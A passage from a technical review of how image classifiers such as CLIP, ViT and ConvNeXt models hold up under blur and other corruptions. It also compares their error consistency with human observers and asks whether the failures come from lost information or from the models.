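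The largest gains came from more training data. BiT networks pretrained on 14 million images and a Noisy Student network trained on 300 million did better than a small ViT trained on ImageNet-1k. Architecture also contributed, since ViTs trained on ImageNet-1k did better than standard convolutional networks. A ViT-L pretrained on 14 million images had higher average accuracy than people. These comparisons use released models, so they have the same weaknesses as the surveys described earlier.

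Most of the eight self-supervised networks were no better than supervised ones, but the three SimCLR versions did unusually well on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. Augmentation explained this advantage, since supervised networks trained with SimCLR's augmentations did just as well. Adversarially trained networks handled random distortions worse as the adversarial training got stronger.

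The short viewing time favours the networks if people could recognize more with a longer look. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the best models also match or beat people on LAION-C, where Li and colleagues showed each picture for 2.5 seconds.

### Blur in web-trained models

Blur remains one of the harder corruptions for models trained on web-scale data. Among the edits tested by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, a type of blur reduced the accuracy of both DINOv2 and CLIP the most. In tests by Odonnat and colleagues, DINOv3 probes lost far more accuracy under motion blur than under contrast loss. These comparisons depend on how strong each edit is, so they don't prove that blur is harder in general.

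Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, evaluated 84 zero-shot CLIP models but tested only the LAION-trained ones on corruptions. They used six corruptions from ImageNet-3DCC: fog, flash, two kinds of focus blur and two kinds of motion blur. One of the motion blurs imitates a camera moving into the scene, much like ImageNet-C's zoom blur.

For each corruption, Tu and colleagues plotted accuracy on corrupted images against clean accuracy and fitted one line to the convolutional models and another to the ViTs. The convolutional line was steeper, and the difference in slope grew with severity, especially for fog and forward motion blur. They concluded that convolutional CLIP models are more robust to these corruptions.

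A steeper line means that corrupted accuracy rises faster with clean accuracy, but it doesn't show which family is ahead at a given clean accuracy. Suppose the lines are $1.2x - 50$ for convolutional networks and $x - 38$ for ViTs, where $x$ is clean accuracy in percent. At 50% clean accuracy, the ViTs have the higher corrupted accuracy (12% versus 10%), but at 70% the convolutional networks do (34% versus 32%).

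Their accuracies for individual models show a much smaller difference between the families. The third column is an average over ImageNet and six sets with natural shifts, and the last is an average over the six corruptions at severity 5:

| Image network | Training data | Ordinary and natural sets | Six corruptions, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | LAION-2B | 64% | 35% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 64% | 34% |
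| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 61% | 32% |
| ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP-400M | 67% | 35% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 68% | 38% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 72% | 42% |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP-400M | 76% | 45% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 78% | 50% |

ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B/16 by one point when the two have the same training data and the same accuracy on the other sets. The claim that architecture strongly affects sensitivity to blur therefore depends mainly on the slopes.

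In this table, the choice of training images matters more than their number. MetaCLIP selects and balances web images using metadata, and DFN filters them with a trained network. For ViT-L/14, switching from LAION-400M to the equally large MetaCLIP set adds 7 points on corrupted images, while switching to the five times larger LAION-2B adds 4. Accuracy on the other sets rises by 8 and 4 points, so these gains look like general improvements rather than specific resistance to corruption. Even the strongest model in the table misclassifies half of the most severely corrupted images.

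### Which pictures people and networks get wrong

Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal behaviour. Error consistency, the $\kappa$ that Li and colleagues used on LAION-C, measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than chance predicts. If the observers are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they are expected to be both right or both wrong on a share

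$$p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the pictures. Two observers who are each 95% accurate have a $p_e$ of 0.905. Even if their errors never overlap, they agree on 90% of the pictures, which sounds impressive but gives a $\kappa$ of $(0.90 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about −0.05. If they fail on exactly the same pictures, $\kappa$ is 1.

In the 2021 comparison, networks of very different kinds made strikingly similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, and they checked this by comparing several networks with an ordinary ResNet-50. These are the values of $\kappa$:

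| Network compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylized | Edges | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S, same training images | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9, restricted to tiny patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

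On all five sets, ResNet-50 shares more errors with a transformer trained on the same images than with a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. However, stylizing replaces the textures of the training photographs, which is an extreme change of data. The result also may not hold for common corruptions, because none of the five sets contains noise or blur.

More accurate networks also made more human-like errors on the five image sets where people were still ahead, including low-pass filtering, but not on the 12 sets where the best networks had overtaken people. Noisy Student was more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them, while CLIP came close to people in accuracy and had one of the highest error consistencies.

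### Lost information or a failing model

A corruption can be hard because it destroys the information needed to tell categories apart, or because a network fails to use information that is still there. The best accuracy that any observer could reach on corrupted pictures $x'$ is

$$A^* = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\max_c P(c \mid x')\right]$$

where $P(c \mid x')$ is the probability that the true category is $c$, given everything the picture contains. If blur makes photographs of two equally common dog breeds identical, no observer can get more than half of those pictures right. Nobody can calculate $A^*$ for real photographs, but every person or network that does well provides a lower limit for it.

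In the 2018 noise experiments, the same design that reached 11% to 14% accuracy on an unfamiliar noise exceeded 70% after training on it. Much of the information was therefore still in the images, and the failure was clearly the networks'. The human lead on low-pass images in 2021 likewise shows that the networks failed to use some of the information in those images. Stronger networks released since then may have closed that gap.

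Human accuracy isn't an upper limit for networks. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures filtered to keep little but the highest frequencies. The networks classified more than half of them correctly, using detail that is nearly invisible to people. When only the lowest frequencies were left and the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour, the networks still classified more than 30% correctly.

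For zoom blur on ImageNet, the low-pass filter raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.6% to 41.8%, so the ordinary network was missing some usable information. It is unclear how much more it missed. Li and colleagues trained networks on their own distortions, and doing the same with zoom blur would give a better lower limit on the usable information.

The number of categories also affects the comparison with people. People in these experiments chose among 16 broad categories, while ImageNet-C has 1,000, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Blur can remove the details that identify a dog's breed but leave enough to show that the animal is a dog. A network can therefore match people on the broad categories and still score poorly on ImageNet-C's blurred images.
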